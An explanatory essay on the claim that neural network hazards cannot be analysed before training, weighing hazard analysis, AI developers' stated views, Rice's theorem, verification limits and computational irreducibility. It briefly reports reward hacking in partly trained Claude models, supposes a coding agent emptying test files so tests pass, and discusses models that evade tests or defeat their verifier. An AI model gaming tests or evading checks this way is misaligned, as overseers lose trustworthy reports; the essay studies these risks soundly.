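# The argument that neural network hazards cannot be analyzed before training

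## The argument and what it claims

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs score well on examples. Programmers write the training procedure but not the rules the finished network uses to answer questions. Some AI developers and theorists argue that because nobody can work out from the plans what a network will do, the only way to find its dangers is to train it and test the result. On this view, a safety review held before training would have nothing to examine.

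The argument bears on AI companies' decisions to commit large budgets to training runs, and on what a regulator could sensibly ask of them at that point. Some versions of the argument are stronger than others, and people who seem to hold it often believe something milder.

### How a network comes to behave as it does

A neural network's architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic it has, how wide they are and how they connect. It does not set the values of the weights, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than 170 billion of them. If x is an input and θ stands for all the weights together, the network computes an output f(x; θ), and a different θ gives a different program.

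Training chooses θ. The training data supply examples, and the objective is a formula L(θ) that measures how badly the network does on them. Starting from random weights, the computer repeats one small step an enormous number of times:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Each training step adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the error fastest, and the small number η sets the size of the adjustment. A network's behaviour is all the outputs or actions that the trained model produces across the inputs it may receive.

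Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then makes it useful, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A model is deployed when customers or the company's own staff start to use it.

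Before training begins, developers have settled the architecture, the objective, the training algorithm and the pretraining text, but the final weights and the behaviour do not yet exist. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, people design only a network's simple structure and its training algorithm, and every ability it acquires is emergent. Developers settle slightly less in advance with reinforcement learning, because they choose the tasks and the scoring rule but not the model's own attempts, which it learns from.

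### A coding agent on the day before training

One example will serve throughout. A lab plans to take a pretrained language model and turn it into a software agent, a program that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs commands on a computer. It will do this by reinforcement learning, and automatic tests will score each attempt: one point if every test passes, nothing otherwise. On the day before the run, the developers know:

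- the starting model, whose weights already exist and which they can test today;
- the tasks, every one of which they can open and read;
- the tests and the scoring rule, including whether the agent will be able to write to the files that hold the tests;
- the commands, network connections and passwords that the agent will have, in training and afterwards;
- the length of the run and the schedule of checkpoints;
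- the record of earlier agents of the same kind.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching faults in trained models, reports that tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on code tasks. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the job. Anthropic's engineers partly fixed the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning.

The lab does not know whether its own agent will do the same, how often, or by what trick. Nor does it know how the agent will handle code unlike anything in the tasks, or whether weeks of training for higher test scores will change how it behaves in ordinary conversation. The list also shows that "before training" is a relative term, since this lab already has a working model from one stage of training and has not yet started the next.

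### Hazard, loss, failure, risk

Safety engineers distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A loss is the harm, such as the deletion of a customer's records. A hazard is a state of a system that, together with unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. For example, an agent has the password to the live database and nobody checks its commands. A failure occurs when a component does not do what its specification requires. Risk combines the likelihood of a loss with its severity.

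A system can fail without creating a hazard, or create a hazard without failing. For example, an agent that crashes on an isolated test machine has failed but endangered nobody. If an agent instead empties the test files so that every test passes, it has fully met the scoring rule, but the company may now ship broken code in the belief that it works. Ladkin (2018) made a version of this point in criticizing AI researchers in *AI and safety*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list. Safety, in the usual engineering sense, means avoiding harm and damage. The topics that the researchers had called "AI safety", such as corrupted training data and models that nobody can interpret, seemed to him more like matters of reliability.

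Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes that engineers use to set requirements before any harm occurs. An analyst studying the coding agent asks what conditions would let a deletion reach live data and what could cause those conditions, rather than predicting whether the agent will delete the data. To write the requirement that no agent in training may hold a live password, the analyst needs some idea of what an agent with a password could do, but does not need to estimate what this particular agent will do.

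### Four premises and two conclusions

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

- **Premise 1 (underivability).** Nobody can derive a network's behaviour, before training, from its architecture, data and objective.
- **Premise 2 (location).** The hazards of a neural network are facts about its behaviour.
- **Premise 3 (no guard without foresight).** Nobody can review, or guard against, a hazard that nobody can identify.
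- **First conclusion.** A safety review before training is empty.
- **Premise 4 (discovery).** Training and testing reveal the hazards in time to act on them.
- **Second conclusion.** Developers should train the network and test it.

The first conclusion depends on all three premises above it. Without Premise 2, some hazards may lie in passwords, permissions and office routines, which the lab already knows before training. Without Premise 3, the lab may be able to protect itself against commands it has never imagined, for instance by running the agent on an isolated machine.

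The second conclusion depends on Premise 4. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth has a reason not to train the network, so unpredictability alone is not a reason to go ahead. The words "in time" also matter, because a coding agent runs commands while it is still in training, and the lab's own staff may be using it before the last test report comes in.

Premise 1 has three versions. In the strong version, prediction before training is impossible in principle. In the practical version, it is beyond present science. In the weak version, developers can foresee some of what a network will do but will miss the rest.

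The weak version is the easiest to believe, but it does not support the first conclusion. A review that catches some hazards and misses others is incomplete, but so are reviews of aircraft and chemical plants, and nobody calls those empty. The practical version can support the conclusion, but only as of a stated date, and only if present science allows no useful predictions, rather than just a few. Even for the strong version, a proof that no method can predict every action of every network would still allow many specific predictions about particular networks. Surprises establish the weak version, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that review is pointless, because that claim needs much more support.

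### Two engineers in 2018

Morgan (2018), replying on the same mailing list in *AI and safety*, objected that Ladkin's remark about reliability missed the larger point. Morgan argued that the only way to deal with AI in critical systems is to build up experience of what can go wrong, and thought that engineers, with current knowledge, could hardly even sort AI mistakes into types.

Ladkin answered "Not at all." IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, already provides another method. Someone who wants to put the network in a specific place in a specific system must show whether the risk of putting it there is acceptable. If it is unacceptable, they must remove the network or reduce the risk by some other means.

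Ladkin used a real example, an MD-11 airliner that NASA and Boeing had flown with a neural network that translated the pilot's ordinary control commands into differences of engine thrust, so that a crew could still steer after losing the control surfaces. The experiment worked, but approval for regular service would be harder to get because airworthiness rules demand evidence of very low risk, of the order of 10⁻⁹ for control systems. Ladkin thought engineers might be able to provide that evidence for a network whose training had ended, given the right mathematical proof of stability, but not for one that kept learning.

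This reply accepts much of Premise 1 but uses it against the argument. If nobody can show that the risk is low, that counts against the network, and it stays out of the aircraft. The review has done its job by finding that the prediction is missing. Guidance under the standard is similarly cautious. *Digital Train Control* (Milburn and Erskine, 2019), a railway safety paper, reports that the guidance marks AI as "positively not recommended" above safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four grades of dependability for a safety function.

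Morgan was not satisfied and replied with an argument close to Premise 3. Morgan argued that AI is valuable because it finds solutions that people do not, and that for the same reason it may create dangers that people never suspect. All hazard analysis depends on identifying how a thing can fail, so unsuspected failures go unmitigated. Morgan, who admitted to writing outside the field, wanted a database of cases in which AI systems had behaved in totally unexpected ways.

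Walter (2018), a third member of the list, had a different impression after looking through such a collection. In *AI and safety*, Walter wrote that the solutions were ingenious and that none seemed to have broken a rule the designers had set. The loopholes were in the rules and the simulated environments. This matters for the coding agent because its rules and environment can be read before training starts.

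Morgan's worry applies more strongly to a coding agent than to the MD-11. Ladkin's method needs a specific function to examine, such as thrust control. An agent that can type any command has no single function and can affect anything its permissions allow. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, also called it an open question how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use.

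### What the developers hold

AI companies' views are closer to Morgan's than to Ladkin's, though not as close as a quick reading suggests. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it finds even the near-future behaviour of AI systems very difficult to predict, and that a priori predictions about the safety of later systems seem "even harder". It treats experiment as the primary source of ground truth. It also notes that theory has misled the field before. For a long time, researchers widely assumed that networks might get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, and so fail to learn. Adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to fool a network, came as a surprise.

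Anthropic expected "a mixture of predictable and surprising developments" and did not call prediction impossible. It planned to train dangerous traits deliberately into small, weak models and measure how the traits vary with size, so that it could forecast them in larger models before those models exist. In the same year, Kaplan (2023) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, that surprising behaviours likely arise from the training data, but by a complicated pathway. This is the practical version of Premise 1, with some of the weak version mixed in.

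Anthropic's later essay, *Putting up Bumpers*, comes closest to making the whole argument. It describes a loop in which developers fine-tune the model, audit it at several points for misalignment (unintended aims or conduct), trace the approximate cause of any warning sign, rewind the training and try again. Monitoring continues after release. The plan relies on a cautious form of Premise 4, that detection "seems tractable". To justify giving the plan priority, the essay adds that existing techniques can probably align the first systems to have the abilities of human experts, and that theory will not, in the short term, reliably predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed.

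The essay acknowledges that its approach means mostly giving up on highly confident and principled arguments for safety. Repeating the same tests may select for models that evade them. Once systems reason much better than people, existing techniques will probably become less effective at aligning them, and the systems may find ways around the tests that no human tester could have caught.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described training as more like growing something than building it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he stresses how hard it is to predict AI behaviour from first principles, but he does so to argue against people who deduce that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He also doubts Premise 4, because a problem may arise in training and stay hidden in testing.

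Amodei's policy essays separate identifying a danger from knowing its exact form and how to test for it, which Premise 1 treats as the same thing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could already name biological weapons and autonomous misbehaviour as dangers, but didn't know exactly what form they would take or have a good way to test for them. In September 2026, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the picture of AI development as a throw of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

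The proposals that went with that essay are hard to reconcile with the first conclusion. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei asked for a risk assessment every time a company begins training a frontier model, and for a government power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. A company can anticipate attempts to steal the weights without knowing what the model will do.

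OpenAI's stated position is weaker still. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI does not assume that it can predict *all* future challenges from theory alone, which hardly anyone would dispute. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is more informative. It reports that staff using a long-running model inside the company saw failures that the tests before deployment had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. OpenAI took the episode as support for learning from deployment in small steps. The episode is also evidence against Premise 4, if "testing" means testing before use.

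Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the strong version of the argument. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals, and he cites Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, in support. In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) extends the claim to capabilities, arguing that there are some that nobody can reliably predict before they appear.

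Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can beat chance and that scaling laws (fitted formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data or computing power) can forecast general trends. He observes that the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose but could predict that it would try to win. He concludes that designers can make AI safer, though never perfectly safe, because they can make some predictions about what they design. Similarly, the coding agent's developers cannot list the commands it will type next month, but they know that training will push it towards passing the tests.

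## Rice's theorem and the limits of proving safe behaviour

Writers who defend the strong version of Premise 1, in which prediction before training is impossible in principle, often appeal to Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property. If safety is a property of the function a program computes, no method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. People disagree about what the theorem implies for one particular AI system, though not about the theorem itself.

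### The theorem and its proof

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can run any ordinary program. Suppose that every such machine has a number, and let φₓ stand for the function that machine number x computes. On some inputs the machine may run for ever and give no output. Let P be a set of such functions, for instance those that never output a command to delete a customer's records. P is non-trivial if at least one computable function belongs to it and at least one does not. Rice's theorem is then:

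If P is non-trivial, no procedure decides, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P.

To decide a question, a procedure must always finish with the right answer. Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. It doesn't cover whether a program's text is shorter than 100 lines or whether the program stops within five steps, and both can be checked.

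The proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a short reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the connection with a tiny program, much like this one:

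```
def program(x):
    other_program(x)
    unsafe_function()
```

The computer reaches the last line only if `other_program` halts. As long as `other_program` cannot call the unsafe function itself, the whole program calls it exactly when `other_program` halts. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever call the unsafe function. Someone could then find out whether any given program halts by putting it in place of `other_program` and running the checker on the whole program. That would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

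The same proof works for properties other than being unsafe. In the general version, the program's last line computes a function that belongs to P. If the program never reaches that line, it computes the empty function, which has no output for any input. If the empty function itself belongs to P, the last line computes a function outside P instead.

### From every program to an AI system

Rice's theorem is about the set of all programs, so applying it to a particular AI system requires a further step. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) supplies that step with an assumption. It models a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input. To contain the machine, a controller must work out whether R will harm people when it runs on D, and block it if so.

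Alfonseca and colleagues then describe a program called HaltHarm, which simulates any Turing machine on any input and then runs a harmful routine. By the argument above, no procedure can tell for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm. They assume that a superintelligence must also be able to simulate every Turing machine, and conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" considers formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but sets it aside because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. The paper argues that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. It also acknowledges that people use smartphones every day with no proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes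 that it won't. The paper says it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, but his own proof uses a different argument. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least all the clever ones. A safety review can often rely on simpler predictions, such as that a machine without a network connection will not send email, and a person can make these without being as smart as the machine.

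*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the obstacle with an AI model designed to defeat its verifier. The model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model misbehaves on some input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves well. Either way the verifier is wrong. The paper concludes that developers should build models from parts already proved sound, instead of trying to check arbitrary models afterwards.

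### One program at a time

CSER objected that engineers are rarely interested in arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system was correctly implemented. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

A particular case of a question can be answerable even when no general method exists for the question. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a sharper example of this in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, although they meant it to show a limit on AI systems that people trust. Their example uses a checker that never makes a false claim but may answer "don't know", and a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and loops forever if the verdict is "always halts". The checker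 can never return that verdict, because the program would then loop and the verdict would be false, so the program stops straight away. Anyone who trusts the checker can therefore prove in a few lines that the program halts, although the checker cannot report it.

HaltHarm is a particular program, yet it defeats every general checker because it runs any program it receives as input. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that solving people's real problems does not require running them. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any Turing machine, but nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

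This answer works better for a program that reads X-rays than for the coding agent, which writes and runs code. No procedure can correctly determine, for every script the agent might write, whether it will ever issue a deletion command. But the lab often doesn't need such a procedure. If the agent works on an isolated machine with no password for the live database, no script that issues the command will delete live records unless the isolation has a flaw.

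CSER also conceded that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, even though no theorem makes them so, and called this a great potential source of risk. Its reply therefore does not refute the practical version of Premise 1.

### Finite networks and very long calculations

Unlike Turing machines, real models have limited memory. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that a deployed language model has a fixed context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, and calculates with finite precision. Such a model is therefore not strictly Turing-complete, meaning that it cannot carry out every possible computation, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) similarly shows that for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, whether some input will produce a given verdict is undecidable in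 general but decidable if the inputs have a maximum length or the arithmetic has a fixed width.

A decidable question can still be infeasible to answer. Melo and colleagues observe that if a network's input is L bits long, an analyst could check its behaviour completely by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. For 300 bits, or fewer than forty letters of plain text, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs.

A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input without testing each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks made of ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once an analyst knows which of the two each unit is doing, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but n units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. The paper showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems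 are a large family with no known method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

They then proved properties of real networks anyway. Their examples were 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Their program delayed splitting the problem into cases as long as it could, and many of the units turned out not to matter. Among other things, they proved that the system will always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and will never report it if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

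A language model is much harder to verify, partly because of its size and partly because nobody can write "does not sabotage the customer's code" as a set of linear inequalities. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) report that verification tools for simpler networks have made substantial progress, while transformers remain "largely out of reach". They also prove that, for a simplified type of transformer, determining whether the network accepts any input can require memory exponential in the size of the network. One reason is that a fairly small transformer can count to enormous numbers. The shortest input accepted by a network of size polynomial in n may be more than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols long, so testing would never find it either.

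The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses transformers constructed to contain these huge counters, and it allows inputs of any length. They leave open whether training would ever produce such a network. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about guarantees of alignment in general, but notes that these results all concern the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify. The results do make it unlikely that anyone will find one procedure that certifies models for all conditions of use.

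### Systems that loop or change themselves

Agents bring back some of the difficulty that finite networks remove. A language model always finishes a single reply because developers cap its length. Melo and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears if a programmer puts the model in a loop, so that its outputs become its next inputs. A limit on the total number of steps restores the guarantee. The coding agent's lab could quickly set such a limit, and every question about what the agent does within it would then be decidable in principle, though usually it would still take far too long to answer.

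Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem reappears in another form under such limits. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. An analyst may be able to check one fixed machine by exhaustive search, but has no general procedure for certifying a property across all finite machines. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering them all, because it might turn into any of them.

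The paper's main result concerns a rule Φ for this rewriting, which takes the number of the current program and gives the number of its next version. If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status under Φ. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by a second AI does not help, because a supervisor capable enough to understand the first system would be subject to the same theorem.

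This is a serious obstacle to a permanent certificate for a system that may rewrite itself in any way. It is much less serious for the coding agent, because the lab's training algorithm changes the weights and the lab can stop training between checkpoints. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, and that no general theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will go wrong.

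### What nine tests leave open

Testing also has limits, which Agarwal demonstrates with a model that has only one weight, θ. The model takes an input x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right output is always 1, and the model counts as aligned if it is right on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries an input in that range cannot tell the two models apart.

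In general, n test inputs cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, and at least one piece must have a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose that the boundary between aligned and misaligned models lies in the middle of that piece. All the models whose θ falls inside the piece give identical test results, whichever side of the boundary they are on. A tester who is determined never to certify a misaligned model must reject all of them, including the aligned ones in half of the piece. The width of that half is at least

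1/(2(n + 1)).

With nine tests, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, this comes to 0.05. The tester has to reject every model with θ up to 0.05, which in this example means every aligned model. With 99 tests the figure falls to 0.005, and no finite number of tests brings it to zero.

The calculation assumes that the boundary falls where the tests are sparse. A tester who knew the boundary was at 0.05 could try that single input and settle almost every case. Someone who read the value of θ in the program would not need any tests. Nobody can read alignment off billions of weights in this way, but the example shows that the limit applies to people who see only a model's outputs.

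Agarwal combines this limit with the hardness of verification to obtain a trilemma. A checking procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the network. Over an unlimited range of inputs, no procedure can be all three (assuming, for ordinary networks, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution). Any two are possible together:

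| Property given up | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers such as Reluplex | Running time may grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Tools that calculate limits on the output over a bounded region of inputs | Some safe systems get no certificate |
| Soundness | Benchmark scores and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | Some unsafe systems pass |

Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both of its inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method that passes ranges of numbers through the layers certified areas covering up to 49% of that region, but was inconclusive for larger ones. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The true minimum may be higher, because the ranges widen as they pass through the layers. An exact solver should be able to settle the question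 for a network this small, since Reluplex handled 300 units.

A regulator can tolerate incompleteness more easily than unsoundness. A regulator who follows Ladkin's rule for the airliner, keeping a network out until there is evidence that the risk is low, will reject some safe networks. The trilemma does not rule out this policy. According to Agarwal, however, all current methods of evaluating alignment give up soundness, and that would include the test reports on the coding agent.

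### Why the theorems do not favour testing

Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who helped write the containment paper, have come close to using computability theory as a reason to build a system and see what it does. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, they write that there are fundamental limits to verifying that code will always have desirable properties, "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior".

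The exception does not follow from Turing's result. A program that has run for a week without stopping may stop tomorrow or never. If some input leads to a forbidden output, a tester with unlimited time who works through all the inputs side by side will eventually find it. If there is no such input, the search never ends, and the tester can never declare the program safe. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of programs in which version t is right on every input up to number t and wrong on all the others. If the test set at each stage also stops at number t, every version gets a perfect score and fails on the next input. Nobody expects that to happen by accident, but it shows that programs can get perfect scores at every stage even if no version is ever right on all inputs.

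Rice's theorem concerns programs that already exist, so whatever it rules out for a finished coding agent, it still rules out after training. What the lab gains by waiting is the agent's weights. Katz and colleagues could not have proved anything about their 45 networks without the final weights. This advantage does not come from computability theory, and it helps analysts both to prove things about the network and to test it. Whether anyone could have worked out the weights without carrying out the training is a separate question, about how far a long computation can be shortened.

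Using Rice's theorem to support Premise 1 therefore makes Premise 4 hard to defend. If a review before training is worthless because there is no general proof of safety, a clean test report after training is worthless for the same reason. Anyone who thinks the report has some value without such a proof has to accept that an incomplete review does too.

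## Computational irreducibility and predicting a training run

If the final weights could be computed without most of the training steps, the lab could examine its coding agent before paying for the run. If no such shortcut exists, Premise 1 has better support than Rice's theorem gives it.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has suspected since the early 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he uses this term to mean that there is no way to significantly reduce the computational work needed to determine what a system will do. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires computing roughly a million steps.

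### Two cellular automata

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates again and again. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. The colour of each new cell depends on the three cells above it: p to the upper left, q directly above and r to the upper right. Two of the 256 possible rules are:

Rule 150: p + q + r (mod 2)

Rule 30: p + q + r + qr (mod 2)

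Here "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. Both rules start from a single black cell.

Rule 150 has a shortcut for finding the colour of the cell beside the centre in any row. Counting the starting row as row 1, the cell in row n is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which ends in six zeros, so the cell in that row is white. The shortcut requires reading twenty digits, while running the rule to that row would take something like a trillion cell updates.

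Rule 30 differs only by the term qr, yet nobody has found a comparable formula for it. Its centre column looks like coin tosses, and 500,025,038 of the first billion cells are black. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the column's nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. This was still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem.

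In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) show that a cellular automaton can be simulated with slightly less work than computing every step. Their method builds a table that gives the result of several steps at once, then uses it to advance the pattern several rows at a time. The table grows exponentially with the number of rows skipped, so the work falls only from about n² to n²/log n. They estimate that a version with a 4.5-petabyte table would need about 60 years to overtake a well-optimized ordinary program.

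The irreducibility of Rule 30 remains a conjecture, and even the conjecture allows for minor savings in computation. Wolfram himself says it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists. Nobody has done so for a rule that fits on one line, so a proof for a particular training run is probably a long way off.

### Undecidability, chaos and randomness

Irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to find an answer. It is easy to confuse with undecidability, which concerns whether any procedure can find the answer at all. For example, anyone can find the colour of Rule 30's centre cell in row one million by running the rule.

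In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting state grow quickly. Weather forecasts fail after a while partly because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas the starting row of Rule 30 is known exactly. A chaotic system can also have a shortcut. For example, repeatedly doubling a number x between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part each time doubles any error at every step, but the nth value is still the fractional part of 2ⁿx.

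Unlike Rule 30, a random process can turn out differently when it starts again from the same state. Training usually involves randomness, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. A lab could record the random numbers and, in principle, repeat a run exactly, but it would have to do all the computation again.

### Wolfram's models of learning

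Wolfram argues in his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that trained networks get their abilities from irreducible computation. Simple programs do a huge variety of complicated things, and on this view training searches among them for something that happens to do the job. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those stones were available.

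His evidence comes from models small enough to draw. One is a rule array, a grid in which every position uses one of two simple rules, and the choice of rule acts as a weight. Training changes one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. In one experiment, this procedure easily produced a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. In another, after 50,000 mutations, an array learned a simple function with jumps in it.

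Different sequences of mutations produced different arrays. Nearly all of them computed the function accurately, but Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in them. A person can solve the 50-step problem by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place, a solution that the random search normally misses. Wolfram concludes that anyone who wants to know in advance what a system will do must make it computationally reducible, and so give up some of its power.

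The models show that learning can succeed without a tidy mechanism, but not that trained networks are irreducible. Wolfram expects irreducibility but does not prove it, even for the arrays. A messy appearance is weak evidence of it. The successive powers of 3 in base 6, which Wolfram prints in his essay on Rule 30, also look complicated, but repeated squaring gives the nth power with only about log n multiplications. The arrays also learn differently from real networks. When Wolfram tried always making the single best change, the nearest equivalent of gradient descent, the search for the function quickly got stuck.

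Anyone who had watched a few searches could have predicted that the next one would produce an array that computes the function, even though nobody could have predicted which array. This result matters more for hazards than Wolfram's essay suggests.

Predictions were harder for inputs outside the training examples. Wolfram ran an array on every possible starting row. The most common outcome was a blank row, and the next most common were the two values that the function takes. He found no simple description of which starting rows led to which outcome, and a slight change to a starting row could change the outcome.

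### What the proofs about training need

Researchers have also proved that gradient training can carry out very complicated computations, but each proof relies on data or a network they built for the purpose.

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, studied training that adjusts the weights after each example. They showed how to translate any logic circuit into a list of training examples. A weight of +1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means the circuit has not yet computed that value. Training on a few examples performs one logical operation on the weights, and a full pass through the list runs the circuit once. The next pass uses the circuit's output as its input.

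Training can therefore imitate any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Problems that can be solved this way form the class PSPACE, which includes some that most computer scientists think are much harder than NP-complete problems. So there is almost certainly no fast method that can always tell from the examples whether the first weight will ever become positive. The proof covers support vector machines, which are simple classifiers, and networks with one hidden layer. It requires examples designed to encode the circuit, presented in the same order on every pass. In the main construction, all the weights start at zero.

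Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, instead put the special construction in the network's starting weights, which they designed rather than chose at random. If some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, their network can learn it almost as well, because training on one example at a time makes the network emulate that algorithm. The result fails if the gradients contain some noise and each step averages over a large enough batch of examples.

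Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, builds a larger network around an ordinary one. Training the larger network simulates, step by step, a Turing machine that calculates good weights for the ordinary network. The construction requires a modified form of gradient descent, chosen starting values, and a handcrafted design with switches that block the training signal. Welper says it is not meant for practical computation.

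The coding agent's lab trains on bug reports rather than encoded circuits, and its starting weights come from pretraining. The proofs make it very unlikely that any fast method could forecast every detail of every possible training run. They don't show whether an ordinary run is hard to forecast, since a problem can be hard in some cases and easy in others. Nobody can currently calculate a large model's final weights without training it, which supports the practical version of Premise 1 better than the theorems do.

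Chatziafratis and colleagues also found that, in the support vector machine version of their theorem, the weights get closer and closer to a single point that depends on the data. They write that, "viewed from afar", the training "is nearly converging", although up close it is astonishingly complex. This limits what the theorem implies, because a run that is very hard to predict in detail can still be easy to predict in outline.

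### Fine-grained and coarse predictions

A fine-grained prediction gives the exact state of a system, such as every weight or every command, while a coarse prediction gives only a summary, such as an average or whether something ever happens. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts to the exact state, but there may still be a shortcut to a summary.

Gases are the classic example of a system that is predictable in aggregate but not in detail. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Engineers can still calculate the pressure on the walls, because pressure depends on the combined effect of all the molecules.

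Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse summaries of this kind in all 256 of the simplest cellular automata and found at least one for 240 of them. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. They grouped its cells in threes, counted a group as black only if all three cells were black, and looked at every third row. The groups followed Rule 128, under which black regions shrink.

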